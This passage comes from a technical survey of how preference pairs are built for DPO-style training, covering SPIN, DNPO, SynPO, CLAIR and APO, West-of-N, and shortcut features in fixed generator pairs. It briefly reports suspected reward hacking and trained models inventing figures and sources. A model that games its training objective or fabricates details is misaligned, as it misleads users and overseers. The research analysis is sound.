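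Another question is whether to discard pairs whose answers have similar ratings. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the difference between the two answers' ratings and trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Models trained on pairs with wider gaps did better on AlpacaEval 2. But about half of all UltraFeedback pairs differ by less than one point, so discarding the close ones would lose much of the data. Their method, MixDPO, instead applies DPO to the pairs with wide gaps first and then uses SFT on the chosen answers from the 7,387 pairs with a gap below 0.5. Pang and colleagues report that it beats ordinary DPO on three chat benchmarks.

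That remedy is unlikely to work for weak pairs. SFT on UltraFeedback's chosen answers helped because those answers were worth imitating, at least for the modest model Pang and colleagues started from. In Geng and colleagues' tests, SFT on weak chosen answers made the models worse. MixDPO also needs a rating for each answer, which constructed pairs lack.

### What the gap contains in reasoning tasks

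One chat answer can be better than another in many ways, but mathematics is simpler in one respect, because a program can check the final result. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used such checks to study what makes up the quality gap between paired answers. They trained Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model from Nvidia, on answers to up to 16,500 mathematics problems.

They first checked that weak pairs work at all in this setting. They used DPO to train Nemotron-8B to prefer answers from s1-7B over answers from s1-3B, both small reasoning models. This improved Nemotron-8B about as much as DPO on verified pairs from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model. SFT on s1-7B's answers made Nemotron-8B worse, as the hypothesis predicts.

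The team then kept s1-3B as the source of the rejected answers and took the chosen ones from increasingly strong models, up to Nemotron-49B. Mathematics scores barely changed, perhaps because Nemotron-8B was already good at the subject. Scores in science and coding, which were not in the training data, kept rising. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the wider gap between chosen and rejected answers, and a judge's ratings showed that gap growing. The difference in step coherence, meaning how logically each step follows from the last, rose from 0.96 points with s1-7B to 2.08 with Nemotron-49B on a five-point scale. But the chosen answers were also improving, so the experiment can't show whether the wider gap or the better answers raised the scores. Pan and colleagues would expect the same result.

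To test how much the final answer matters, Lee and colleagues had one model, Nemotron-4B, write all the answers to 3,500 problems. They then built four kinds of preference pair, covering every combination of correct and incorrect for the preferred and rejected answers. All four kinds raised Nemotron-8B's mathematics average, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even the pairs that preferred an incorrect answer to a correct one. Pairs that preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one did best, and pairs of two incorrect answers did worst.

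Lee and colleagues conclude that much of what the model learns comes from the quality of the reasoning, not the final answer. This may be right, but it doesn't easily explain why training on reversed pairs, which prefer the incorrect answer, also improved the model. Correct answers probably tend to have better reasoning, so reversed pairs should have taught worse reasoning. In Geng and colleagues' controls, reversed labels did lower the scores. Lee and colleagues' result suggests that some of the improvement had little to do with the labels and could have come from any DPO training on similar answers. Training on randomly labelled pairs would help test this.

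Lee and colleagues also looked for the most useful pairs of s1-32B and s1-3B answers. A judge rated every answer on five aspects of its reasoning, and the team trained on the pairs with the widest gap in each aspect. Training on the best 5,000 pairs gave scores on hard mathematics problems within 0.65 points of the 60% reached with all 16,500, and training on as few as 1,000 improved on the model before this training by up to 2.3 points. Step coherence was the most reliable aspect to select on. These results could partly reflect diminishing returns from more data rather than the selection, and the method needs a judge, which constructed labels were supposed to replace.

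Labels based on model size may also indicate little about which answer is correct. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) compared such labels with known answers and found that only 17.6% to 23.6% of pairs had one correct and one incorrect answer. In most of the other pairs, both answers were wrong. When only one answer was correct, it came from the larger model in about 66% of pairs from reasoning tasks and in 84.5% to 89.1% of pairs from agentic tasks, in which a model acts in several steps.

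Even so, a better generator did not always produce a better student. Qwen3-8B was trained on pairs from the 7B and 3B versions of ZeroSearch, a family of models trained to look up information. Its score then fell by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a test of questions that require combining several facts. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines another risk of such data, which is that a single pair of generators can pass on biases.

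## Pairs from sampling, revision and deliberate damage

Developers can also start with one model and one prompt, and create the difference between the two answers afterwards. The model in training writes an answer, and the developer pairs it with one from an existing dataset, a revision, a better or worse sample, or a damaged copy. These methods don't need opposed prompts or a weaker generator, but most need other help, such as good answers to compare against or a reward model trained on human labels.

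### Existing answers against the model's own

After SFT, a developer still has the dataset of prompts and answers, but the model gains little from imitating it again. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) turned this data into preference pairs. In self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), the model answers the dataset's prompts, and each pair has the dataset's answer as the chosen one and the model's answer as the rejected one. After each round of training, the updated model writes new rejected answers for the next round. SPIN uses no judge or reward model, so its labels are right only while the dataset's answers are better than the model's.

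Chen and colleagues derive the loss from a game between two versions of the model. The new version is trained to distinguish the dataset's answers from the old version's, while the old version's objective is to generate answers that can't be told apart from the dataset's. With the usual logistic function, the result is the DPO loss, with λ in place of β and the previous round's model as the frozen reference.

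Training stops by itself if the distribution of the model's answers comes to match that of the dataset. Each pair is then equally likely to occur with its two answers swapped. If an update puts answer A ahead of answer B by a margin of 1, the loss is 0.31 on pairs that prefer A and 1.31 on pairs that prefer B. The average is 0.81, higher than the 0.69 for the unchanged model. Any other nonzero margin also raises the average, because the loss curve bends upwards. Chen and colleagues also prove the converse, that while the two distributions differ, some value of λ lets the model lower the loss further.

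The dataset's answers therefore set a ceiling, as the paper acknowledges. However, Pan and colleagues' formula implies that a single round can overshoot it when λ is 0.1, the value used in most rounds. Suppose that 70% of the dataset's answers show their working but only 60% of the model's do. Training until the loss reached its minimum would raise the model's share to about 99% in one round and reduce it almost to zero in the next. Stopping early presumably prevents such swings. Chen and colleagues also raised λ to 5 in the last round to keep the changes small.

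The starting model was a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned with SFT on UltraChat200k, a set of chatbot conversations, and the 50,000 prompts came from the same set. The average in the table covers six benchmarks.

| Training | Average | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 |
| One more pass of SFT | 57.23 | 25.85 | 44.39 | 57.89 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 |
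| SPIN, round 2 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 |
| DPO on 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4 | 61.31 | 33.43 | 55.19 | 58.52 |

SPIN outperformed the DPO model in its second round without any new data, although its gains were close to zero by the fourth. More than three quarters of the total improvement came from GSM8K and TruthfulQA. Training longer on the first round's pairs did not match the second round's score, so the new rejected answers seem to have helped.

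The paper calls the dataset's answers human-annotated, but also reports that OpenAI's Turbo models produced the UltraChat conversations. In this experiment, SPIN therefore resembled the stronger-over-weaker recipe, with an OpenAI model as the stronger generator.

The model seems to have learned to give a disclaimer better than it learned to be cautious about figures. When asked how most commuters in Southampton travel, it first made up exact shares, including 55% by car. The dataset's answer disclaimed any current data and named buses. After one round, the model opened with a similar disclaimer and gave no percentages. But two rounds later, when asked about economic growth in Horsham, it disclaimed recent data and then gave growth forecasts to one decimal place, which it attributed to a 2019 PwC report.

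### When more rounds stop helping

Yang, Le and colleagues (2025) found two problems when they ran SPIN for *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization*. GPT-4o-mini rated around 30% of the model's answers as good as the dataset's or better, so SPIN was probably mislabelling many pairs. The model also hardly changed after the first round. The probabilities it gave its new answers were nearly the same as the previous round's and stayed far from those of the chosen answers.

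The DNPO method reintroduces a judge to set the labels. GPT-4o-mini scores both answers from 0 to 100, and the higher-scoring one becomes the chosen answer, regardless of its source.

To restart stalled learning, DNPO adds random noise to the frozen reference model's predictions for the rejected answer. A small extra layer learns how much noise to add, with a penalty for adding too much. This layer trains to shrink the margin between the two answers, while the model trains to widen it. For example, if the noise lowers the reference model's log-probability for a rejected answer by 10, then at β = 0.1 the pair starts with a margin of −1. Its weight in the gradient rises from 0.5 to 0.73, so it has more influence on the model's update.

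Yang, Le and colleagues say that SPIN needs the noise because the chosen and rejected answers start out far apart in probability, which leaves little loss to reduce. That does not follow from the loss, because the margin is zero at the start of each round, as in any DPO run, however far apart the answers are. The noise may well help instead by making the model keep learning from pairs that it would otherwise soon separate.

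DNPO raised a Mistral-7B model's average over six benchmarks from 58.7 to 61.2, while SPIN ended at 58.6. On Llama 3.2 3B, DNPO's gain was smaller, from 51.4 to 52.8, and SPIN ended at 51.7. In separate tests that added one component at a time to SPIN-trained models, the noise helped more than the relabelling in every round.

SPIN did much worse here than in Chen and colleagues' own experiments. GSM8K fell from 31.8 to 27.5 over the four rounds, whereas Chen and colleagues had seen a 12-point rise. Yang, Le and colleagues used 20,000 prompts instead of 50,000 and scored two of the benchmarks differently, so their set-up may partly explain the stagnation.

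The paper's examples also cast doubt on some of the corrected labels. For a prompt requesting a review of a recently bought garment, the paper prefers the model's answer, which praises a blouse as if the model had owned it, to the dataset's answer, which says that it cannot buy or review clothes. That preference is defensible if the user wanted creative writing, but the DNPO model also gave unsupported details in response to factual questions. In one example that the paper lists as an improvement over SPIN, a user asked about the wooden box for a certain wine. The DNPO model gave the box's measurements and described a felt lining, none of which was in the prompt, while the SPIN model replied that it lacked the details.

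### Draft against revision

The chosen answer in a preference pair can be a revision instead of the dataset's answer. Bai and colleagues used their revisions for SFT. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2024) later trained a model to write such revisions for preference pairs in SynPO, the method described in *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data*. They first trained two helper models from the same initial model, using 18,000 UltraFeedback prompts and GPT-4 Turbo's answers as seed data.

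The first is a prompt generator. For each seed prompt, the team picked two keywords from it and one unrelated keyword from another prompt, then trained the model to write the original prompt from all three, so that it learned to ignore words that did not fit. They then used keywords from paragraphs of web text to generate 50,000 new prompts per round.

The second helper is a response improver, trained to take a seed prompt and the current model's answer and produce GPT-4 Turbo's answer. It then rewrites the model's answers to the new prompts, and these rewrites become the chosen answers. The rejected answer always comes from the initial model. In the first round, this is the draft the improver rewrote, but in later rounds the improver rewrites a newer model's draft, so the difference between the chosen and rejected answers also reflects the model's progress since the start.

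The revision determines each pair's label, but a scoring model then drops every pair without a clear difference in score. For Mistral-7B, the scoring model was PairRM, a small model that compares two answers. For Llama 3 8B, it was ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3.

The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates for Llama 3 8B.

| Training | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Initial model | 5.4 |
| SFT on the 18,000 seed answers | 20.1 |
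| Preference training, seed answers over the initial model's own | 11.6 |
| SFT on the seed answers, then preference training on such pairs | 24.6 |
| UltraFeedback pairs, judged by GPT-4 | 22.0 |
| SynPO, round 1 | 10.6 |
| SynPO, round 2 | 23.4 |
| SynPO, round 3 | 28.6 |
| SynPO, round 4 | 32.1 |

SFT on the seed answers alone accounts for more than half of SynPO's gain, although Dong and colleagues describe the method as a model boosting itself. SynPO's contribution is to extend the training signal from those answers to many more prompts, and it took three rounds to outperform the simpler approach of SFT followed by preference training. Using generated prompts instead of UltraFeedback's made little difference. In a test with 20,000 prompts from each source, the generated prompts gave a win rate of 24.3%, and UltraFeedback's gave 23.8%.

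Llama's score on the math benchmark GSM8K rose from 51.9 to 55.7, while Mistral's dropped from 34.7 to 25.3 in the third round and recovered only to 31.1. Dong and colleagues think ArmoRM was better than PairRM at removing wrong answers, though they did not test this by swapping the two. If they are right, revisions alone do not give reliable labels on questions with a correct answer.

### Revisions that change very little

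A full rewrite changes length and tone along with the content, and the trained model can learn from any of these differences. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, therefore tried to keep the revision close to the draft. In their method, CLAIR, Llama 3 8B Instruct writes the draft, and GPT-4 Turbo makes it clearer, more correct and more engaging while changing as little as possible. The draft is the rejected answer and the revision the chosen one. CLAIR needs no judge or reward model, but it needs a model that can revise reliably, and GPT-4 Turbo was much stronger than the model being trained.

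Small changes should help because of how the DPO loss is calculated. A model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for each word, given the words before it. If the draft and the revision share their first 40 words, those words add the same amount to both log-ratios and cancel out, so the training signal starts at the first edit. After that, even identical words don't cancel exactly, because the text before them differs.

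In one example, the user supplies a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris. The draft gives the number in Paris as two in one sentence and three in the next. GPT-4 Turbo's revision corrects the count and keeps the outline, but adds a remark about Paris's "iconic status as a culinary capital", so training on the pair encourages a little padding as well as accurate counting.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared CLAIR with three other datasets on the same 32,000 prompts. In one, GPT-4 Turbo judged two answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Another used UltraFeedback's existing judged pairs, in which about 80% of the chosen answers came from models weaker than Llama 3 8B Instruct. The last paired the draft with an answer that GPT-4 Turbo wrote from scratch, so a strong model still wrote one of the answers, as in CLAIR, but the two answers no longer matched closely.

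They suspected that DPO was also part of the problem, because its loss does not determine whether the chosen answer becomes more or less likely. That should depend on the model. If the chosen answers would score 8 out of 10 and the model already writes at a 9, making them more likely does harm. Their alternative, anchored preference optimization (APO), has two main versions. Write r_c and r_r for β times the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers:

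APO-zero loss = −σ(r_c) + σ(r_r)

APO-down loss = σ(r_c) − σ(r_c − r_r)

APO-zero raises the likelihood of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, weighting the two changes separately. Suppose the rejected answer has become far less likely, with r_r at −5, while r_c is still 0. DPO nearly stops training on this pair, giving both answers a weight of only 0.007. APO-zero also gives the rejected answer very little weight, but it gives the chosen one its maximum weight of 0.25. APO-down first lowers the likelihood of the rejected answer, and once the two are well apart, it lowers that of the chosen answer too. It suits data in which the chosen answers are worse than the model's own.

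The team trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for 18 passes over each dataset and tested it after every pass on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The table gives the average change from the model's starting score of 41.45%. The second column gives the percentage of the distinct tokens in a pair of answers that appear in both.

| Preference data | Shared tokens (%) | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
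|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR revisions | 43.1 | −1.7 | +2.9 | −5.2 |
| Model's own answers, judged | 39.1 | +0.6 | 0.0 | +1.6 |
| Other models' answers, judged | 18.1 | −0.7 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own answers over the drafts | 24.4 | −6.9 | −2.7 | −12.5 |

The first and last rows support the case for small revisions. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answers in both. Its revisions helped, but with its unrevised answers, only SFT improved the average. Geng and colleagues did well with unrevised answers from a stronger model, but neither answer in their pairs came from the model in training, and both came from one model family. Here, the model in training wrote the drafts and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answers, so nearly every pair also showed the difference between the two models' habits.

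Of the three losses in the table, only APO-zero raised the average with CLAIR's pairs, although KTO-pair, which the team also tested, gained 0.8 points. Razin and colleagues' likelihood displacement might explain why DPO failed, because a draft and a light revision are probably similar in the way that makes chosen answers lose probability under DPO. But the evidence that DPO fails on these pairs is weak, because on a later version of the benchmark with different questions, it gained 2.8 points on average, and APO-zero gained 4.4.

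The paper's main reported gain of 7.65 points, which closes 45% of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo, comes from the best of 18 checkpoints. The team picked that checkpoint by its score on the same test, so the figure is probably too high. On AlpacaEval 2, training on the model's own judged answers with APO-down gave the largest gain (7.6 points), ahead of CLAIR with APO-zero (5.1 points).

### The best and worst of many samples

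Sampling is the simplest way to get different answers from one model, but it doesn't label which answer is better. Two samples from the same prompt are generated the same way, so the methods in this group depend on a reward model or a judge to score them.

In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) used the approach to train better reward models. They first trained a base preference model on half of a dataset of comparisons. The language model then generated 64 answers to each of the remaining prompts, and the preference model compared them in a tournament to select the best as the chosen answer and the worst as the rejected one. Finally, they trained a new reward model on equal numbers of original and generated pairs. The method's name combines best-of-N and worst-of-N.

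Taking the two extremes makes a labelling error less likely. A base model that cannot reliably order two middling answers may still correctly rank the best of 64 above the worst. Pace and colleagues prove a version of this. If the base model's preference probabilities are never off by more than ε, then with enough samples the label is right with probability at least 1 − 2ε, or 80% for ε = 0.1. The factor of two is easiest to see when the pool eventually contains a pair that every reader would order the same way. The base model must give that pair a probability of at least 1 − ε. The pair it selects scores at least as high, and that pair's true probability can be lower than its score by at most another ε.

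The bound's weakness is that ε must cover every possible pair, including the strangest answers, and a search for the highest and lowest scores tends to find answers that the base model misjudges. Pace and colleagues reduce this risk by dropping pairs on which the base model has low confidence and answers to which the language model assigns low probability.

West-of-N raised the reward model's accuracy by up to about 2.3% in tests on summaries of Reddit posts, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and UltraFeedback. The paper cites an earlier estimate that doubling the training data adds about 1%. The gains were larger when the base model was better, which fits the theorem. People supplied the original comparisons in the first two datasets, and GPT-4 supplied those in UltraFeedback. West-of-N can therefore extend a set of existing labels, but it needs some labels to start.

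The worst sample is a less obvious choice for the rejected answer when the pairs go straight into DPO. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) treats the reward scores for each prompt as a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ (not the σ function in the loss). It sorts the answers into seven positions along this distribution and builds a dataset for each of the 21 possible pairings. Answers at μ − 2σ worked best as the rejected answers (for example, a score of about 6 when the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 2).

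In a normal distribution, only about one answer in 44 scores below μ − 2σ. The worst of five samples is typically 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, the worst of 64 is 2.3 below, and the worst of 1,000 is 3.2 below. A rule that always rejects the worst sample will therefore pick more and more bizarre failures as the pool grows. The μ − 2σ point is fixed, so extra samples only make it easier to find an answer close to it. The paper reports that performance with its own selection rule kept improving as the number of samples grew.

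Small pools have the opposite problem. Dong and colleagues also tried pairing the best and worst of five samples, scored by the same models that filtered SynPO's data. After four rounds, Llama 3 8B won 14.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 32.1% for SynPO. Five samples from one weak model probably differ too little, although SynPO also learned from GPT-4 Turbo's answers, which this baseline lacked.

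*Finding the Sweet Spot* acknowledges that the μ − 2σ rule requires a strong reward model. Generating many answers to every prompt also takes a lot of compute.

### Intact against damaged

Making an answer worse is much easier than improving it through revision, which can fail. If a developer starts with a sound answer and spoils one part of it, the preference label is correct as long as the change really makes the answer worse. The developer doesn't need to have the pair scored, but does need to confirm that the original answer was sound.

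Wang and colleagues' altered instructions rely on a related idea, since they produce a rejected answer that is well written but doesn't address the question. The clearest example of direct damage comes from image generation, where models often draw people with malformed bodies. *Towards Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (2026) takes an image of a person and degrades the anatomy in one region, leaving the rest unchanged, so the two images differ mainly in the fault the model should avoid.

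The paper compares four ways of making pairs, with the same prompts, the same number of pairs and ordinary DPO.

| Method | Chosen image | Rejected image | What fixes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ranking | The higher-scoring of two generated images | The lower-scoring one | A reward score |
| Extremes of a pool | The highest-scoring of many generated images | The lowest-scoring one | A reward score |
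| Damage to real images | A photograph of a person | The same photograph with damaged anatomy | The damage |
| Damage to generated images | A generated image that a person has checked | The same image with damaged anatomy | The damage |

The last two rows separate the effect of the damage from the effect of the intact image's source. Photographs have sound anatomy but look unlike the model's own output. Generated images look more like that output but may already be malformed, so people have to check them. This is less work than comparing pairs, because they only approve or reject one image at a time.

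Text is just as easy to damage. A developer can change a number, delete a step or reverse a claim. It is harder to choose damage that resembles the model's real mistakes, but a model gains little from learning to avoid errors it would not have made.

### One question, three pairs

Suppose a user asks what a £60 coat costs after 20% off and then another 10% off the reduced price. The model's draft is correct but brief: "The first discount brings it to £48 and the second to £43.20." Revision, sampling and damage each turn this example into a different preference pair.

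| Method | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | What fixes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision | "The first discount brings it to £48. The second takes off 10% of £48, or £4.80, so the coat costs £43.20. That is 28% off in total, not 30%." | The draft | The order of writing |
| Sampling | "£60 − £12 = £48, and £48 − £4.80 = £43.20." | "20% and 10% make 30%, so the coat costs £42." | A reward model's scores |
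| Damage | The draft | "The first discount brings it to £48 and the second to £42.20." | The changed figure |

Both answers in the revision pair reach the right price, so the pair cannot teach the model to calculate more accurately. It teaches the model to show the second step and to warn against adding the percentages. The preferred answer is also longer, and across thousands of such pairs the model may learn to write longer answers more readily than it learns to explain the calculation better.

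Sampling produced the most informative mistake, because the model does sometimes add the two percentages, and training on this pair makes that error less likely. The draft isn't in the pair because its score was neither high nor low enough. The method depends on the reward model's scores, however. A reward model that scores mainly on layout might rate a neatly set out answer of £42 above a terse £43.20, and training on that pair would make the error more likely.

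The damaged pair has the most certain label but teaches the narrowest lesson. Its two answers are identical up to the final price, so everything before that cancels out of the DPO loss, and the whole signal comes from the digits that differ. The model learns to prefer £43.20 to £42.20. This may make it more careful with other subtractions, but neither answer contains the mistake of adding 20% and 10% to get 30%. The draft is the chosen answer here but the rejected one in the revision pair, so a developer who mixed the two datasets would be training the model both towards and away from the same sentence.

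## How constructed pairs teach the wrong lesson

When a rule labels the larger model's answer as chosen, some labels are wrong because the smaller model sometimes gives the better answer. Training can also teach the wrong lesson when every label is right. If the larger model uses more bullet points, the trained model can learn to add bullet points without learning what made the chosen answers better. Bullet points are then a shortcut feature, a trait that predicts the label without improving the answer. More data can make up for the training signal lost to random labelling errors, but more pairs from the same generators only reinforce a shortcut feature.

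### What a wrong label costs

The cost is easiest to calculate for the simplified loss in Geng and colleagues' proof, which is linear in the margin between the two answers:

loss = −( log p(chosen) − log p(rejected) )

Suppose that training on a correctly labelled pair changes the model's parameters by g. Swapping the label only changes the sign of the loss, so the same pair then changes them by −g. If a share e of the labels is wrong, and the errors fall at random, the average change is

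(1 − e) × g − e × g = (1 − 2e) × g

If 20% of the labels are wrong, 60% of the signal remains. At 50% no signal remains, and above 50% the model learns the opposite of what the developer intended.

Wrong labels shrink the signal but not the random variation from pair to pair, so a developer needs about 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many pairs for the same reliability, where e is the share of labels that are wrong. When 20% are wrong, that is 2.8 times as many. This is often practical with constructed labels, since each extra pair takes only the computation for two answers.

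DPO's loss is not linear, but the arithmetic holds at the start of training because every pair has the same weight. Wrongly labelled pairs then gain weight as the model learns the right order. If every pair taught the same single preference, the effects of right and wrong labels would balance once the model's preference for the better answer reached 80%, the share of correct labels. Random errors would weaken that preference but not reverse it.

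GPT-4o disagreed with the size rule on 19.5% of Geng and colleagues' pairs. Even if the size rule was wrong in every disagreement, 61% of the signal would have survived, which helps explain why GPT-4o's labels did not improve the average score. The real loss was probably smaller, since many of the disputed answers may have been nearly equal in quality.

### When a habit predicts the label

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci et al., October 2026) gives a formula for how well a habit predicts the label when the same two generators write every pair. Suppose the stronger generator puts its final result in a box in 90% of its answers to mathematics problems, and the weaker one in 20%. Someone who can see only the boxes would guess that the chosen answer is the one with a box.

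- In 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of pairs, only the chosen answer has a box, and the guess is right.
- In 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of pairs, only the rejected answer has a box, and the guess is wrong.
- In the remaining 26%, both answers have a box or neither does, and a coin toss is right half the time, which adds 13%.

The guesses are right in 85% of pairs. With p_c for the share of the chosen generator's answers that show the habit, and p_r for the rejected generator's share, the same steps give

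accuracy = p_c (1 − p_r) + ½ [ p_c p_r + (1 − p_c)(1 − p_r) ] = ½ + ½ (p_c − p_r)

If the rejected generator has the habit more often, the guesser picks the answer without it, so the general formula is

accuracy = ½ + |p_c − p_r| / 2

Curci and colleagues assume that the two generators write independently, but the result holds without that assumption. Ties count as half correct, so accuracy depends only on the difference between the rates of right and wrong guesses, which is p_c − p_r. The formula does not depend on the number of pairs, so the box is as good a predictor in a million pairs as in a thousand.

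Correctness follows the same formula, and it often predicts the label poorly. Qwen 2.5 3B solves 77.7% of GSM8K problems and Qwen 2.5 1.5B solves 66.2%. Someone who knew only which answers were right would correctly guess which one came from the larger model about 56% of the time. Any formatting habit whose frequency differs between the two models by more than 11.5 points would predict the label better.

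DPO makes this worse because it gives less weight to pairs the model already orders correctly. If the boxes alone put the chosen answer ahead by a margin of 3, the pair's weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.05. Anything else the model could have learned from the pair, such as better arithmetic, then has a tenth of its original influence.

A dataset's averages can hide a habit. In a dataset that is half mathematics and half chat, the stronger generator might use numbered lists in 80% of its mathematics answers and 20% of its chat answers, while the weaker one does the reverse. Both use lists in 50% of answers overall, but within each subject, whether an answer has a list predicts its label with 80% accuracy. The trained model receives the prompt as input, so it can learn to use lists in mathematics and avoid them in chat. Checking that chosen and rejected answers have the same average length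 or layout is therefore not enough.

### Single pairs against judged data

To test whether such habits do harm, Curci and colleagues modified the preference data for OLMo2-1B-SFT, an open model with 1 billion parameters. In the original data, many models wrote the answers and a judge ranked them. The team kept the prompts, which mainly cover instruction following, mathematics and coding, but replaced the answers with new ones from two models of the same family, always marking the larger model's answer as chosen.

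Training on the original data raised OLMo2-1B-SFT's average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, from 38.75. Data from each of five different generator pairs changed it by between −0.88 and +0.67 points, with a mean change of −0.14.

The team also trained six instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on seven benchmarks. Training on the judged data raised every model's average score, by 0.5 to 3.8 points. Training on pairs from Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 0.6B lowered the average for three models, by up to 3.0 points, and raised it for the other three by less than the judged data did.

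During training, the models learned to favour the chosen answer more often in the single-generator pairs than in the judged ones, by about 27 percentage points. The benchmark scores did not show a similar gain, so Curci and colleagues suspect reward hacking, in which a model improves on the training objective without improving at the task. That is plausible, but the comparison is fair only if the real quality gap between answers was the same in both datasets. The gap may have been larger between answers from Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 0.6B than between the judged answers, which would also make those pairs easier to order.

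Length was the most obvious difference between the generators. The last column of the table is an average over Qwen2 1.5B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen1.5 4B and Mistral 7B, the four other models the team trained on every dataset.

| Preference data | Chosen answer is longer (%) | Median difference (characters) | Change in OLMo2-1B-SFT | Average change in four other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, many generators and a judge | 55.3 | 64 | +4.8 | +2.5 |
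| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 81.7 | 510 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 81.5 | 524 | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87.0 | 723 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 47.7 | 0 | −0.9 | +0.5 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | 43.8 | −8 | −0.4 | +1.0 |

Length alone does not explain the poor results. The OLMo 2 pairs had almost no length difference but still fell far short of the judged data. The Qwen3 pairs, in which the chosen answer was usually longer, were the best single pairs for OLMo2-1B-SFT and the worst for the other four models.

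Curci and colleagues looked at layout in answers to GSM8K problems. They reduced each answer to 11 style features, such as boxed results, bold text, bullet points and the number of backslashes and dollar signs, and trained a simple classifier on these features to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a chosen answer above a rejected one when each is drawn at random, would be 50% if it were guessing. It was 83% on one of the OLMo 2 pairs and 100% on another pair, picked to show how extreme the problem can be.

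A classifier could thus separate the second pair's answers perfectly without using the mathematics. But the paper gives no such figure for the judged data, so it is unclear how unusual these results are. It also does not show that style caused the poor benchmark scores. Curci and colleagues consider removing the shortcuts directly impractical, because the shortcuts differ between subjects and nobody can list them all in advance.

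### Why Geng and colleagues got a different result

The formula also applies to Geng and colleagues' data, which came from fixed pairs of generators too, yet models trained on it improved almost as much as those trained on judged data. Curci and colleagues tested OLMo2-1B-SFT on IFEval, TruthfulQA, GSM8K and a version of MATH. Geng and colleagues also used these four benchmarks, though the exact settings differ. The table gives average changes on the four.

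| Trained model | Judged data | Fixed generator pair |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT (Geng and colleagues) | +9.50 | +9.25 |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT (Geng and colleagues) | +6.95 | +6.13 |
| OLMo2-1B-SFT (Curci and colleagues) | +4.80 | −0.14 |

The choice of benchmarks therefore cannot explain the disagreement. These figures exclude Geng and colleagues' large gains on AlpacaEval 2, which Curci and colleagues did not use.

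Differences between the trained models are a more likely reason. OLMo-2-7B-SFT is seven times the size of OLMo2-1B-SFT, which belongs to the same family, and a small model may pick up a layout habit more easily than better reasoning. Most of the other models in the new experiments were finished assistants, which may have had less to gain. But the judged data still improved them, and *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* reports that Qwen3-8B, another finished assistant, gained about 4.7 points on reasoning tasks from the best of three fixed pairs.

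The generators differed too. Curci and colleagues did not test Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B, the pair behind Geng and colleagues' best result. In Geng and colleagues' datasets, the rejected answers were longer on average, probably because the smaller models repeated themselves endlessly. The largest gap was between Qwen 2.5 0.5B, whose rejected answers averaged 1,318 tokens, and 1.5B, whose chosen answers averaged 777. Such pairs usefully teach a model not to ramble. Curci and colleagues discarded every answer that hit the length limit, which removed these failures from their data.

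Decoding probably mattered less, because both teams chose settings that make a generator's output patterns more regular. Curci and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.2, which keeps a model close to its most likely words, and Geng and colleagues always took Llama's most likely word. The prompts also differed, since the Tülu 3 collection is about twice as large as the 128,000 pairs each model trained on in Curci and colleagues' runs. But prompts can't fully explain the difference in results, because the judged data used the same prompts.

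Tuning may account for part of the gap. Geng and colleagues varied the learning rate, β and the amount of data, then took the best of five random seeds for their strongest dataset, as the Tülu 3 team did. Curci and colleagues used a fixed number of steps. They found that a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ often did serious damage with fixed pairs, so they extended their search down to 10⁻⁸ to keep the comparison fair.

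Their main comparison also changes several things at once. Moving from the original data to a fixed pair replaces the generators, reduces their number from many to two, and swaps the judge for the size rule. Geng and colleagues saw little difference when they changed only the labels, which suggests that in the newer experiments the change in answers mattered more than the loss of the judge. Settling this would require training OLMo2-1B-SFT on Geng and colleagues' generator pair, or OLMo-2-7B-SFT on Curci and colleagues' pairs, and neither paper reports doing so.

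Fixed pairs do work in other settings. For example, Lee and colleagues improved a reasoning model with pairs from s1-7B and s1-3B. Overall, the evidence suggests that a fixed pair can match judged data, but its success depends on the generators and the trained model in ways nobody can yet predict.

### Mixing more generators

Mixing generators with different habits should make each habit less useful as a shortcut. Suppose three generator pairs contribute equally to a dataset, and the gaps in their use of bold text are +0.7, −0.5 and +0.1. The average gap is 0.1, so bold text predicts the label with only 55% accuracy, compared with 85% for the first pair alone.

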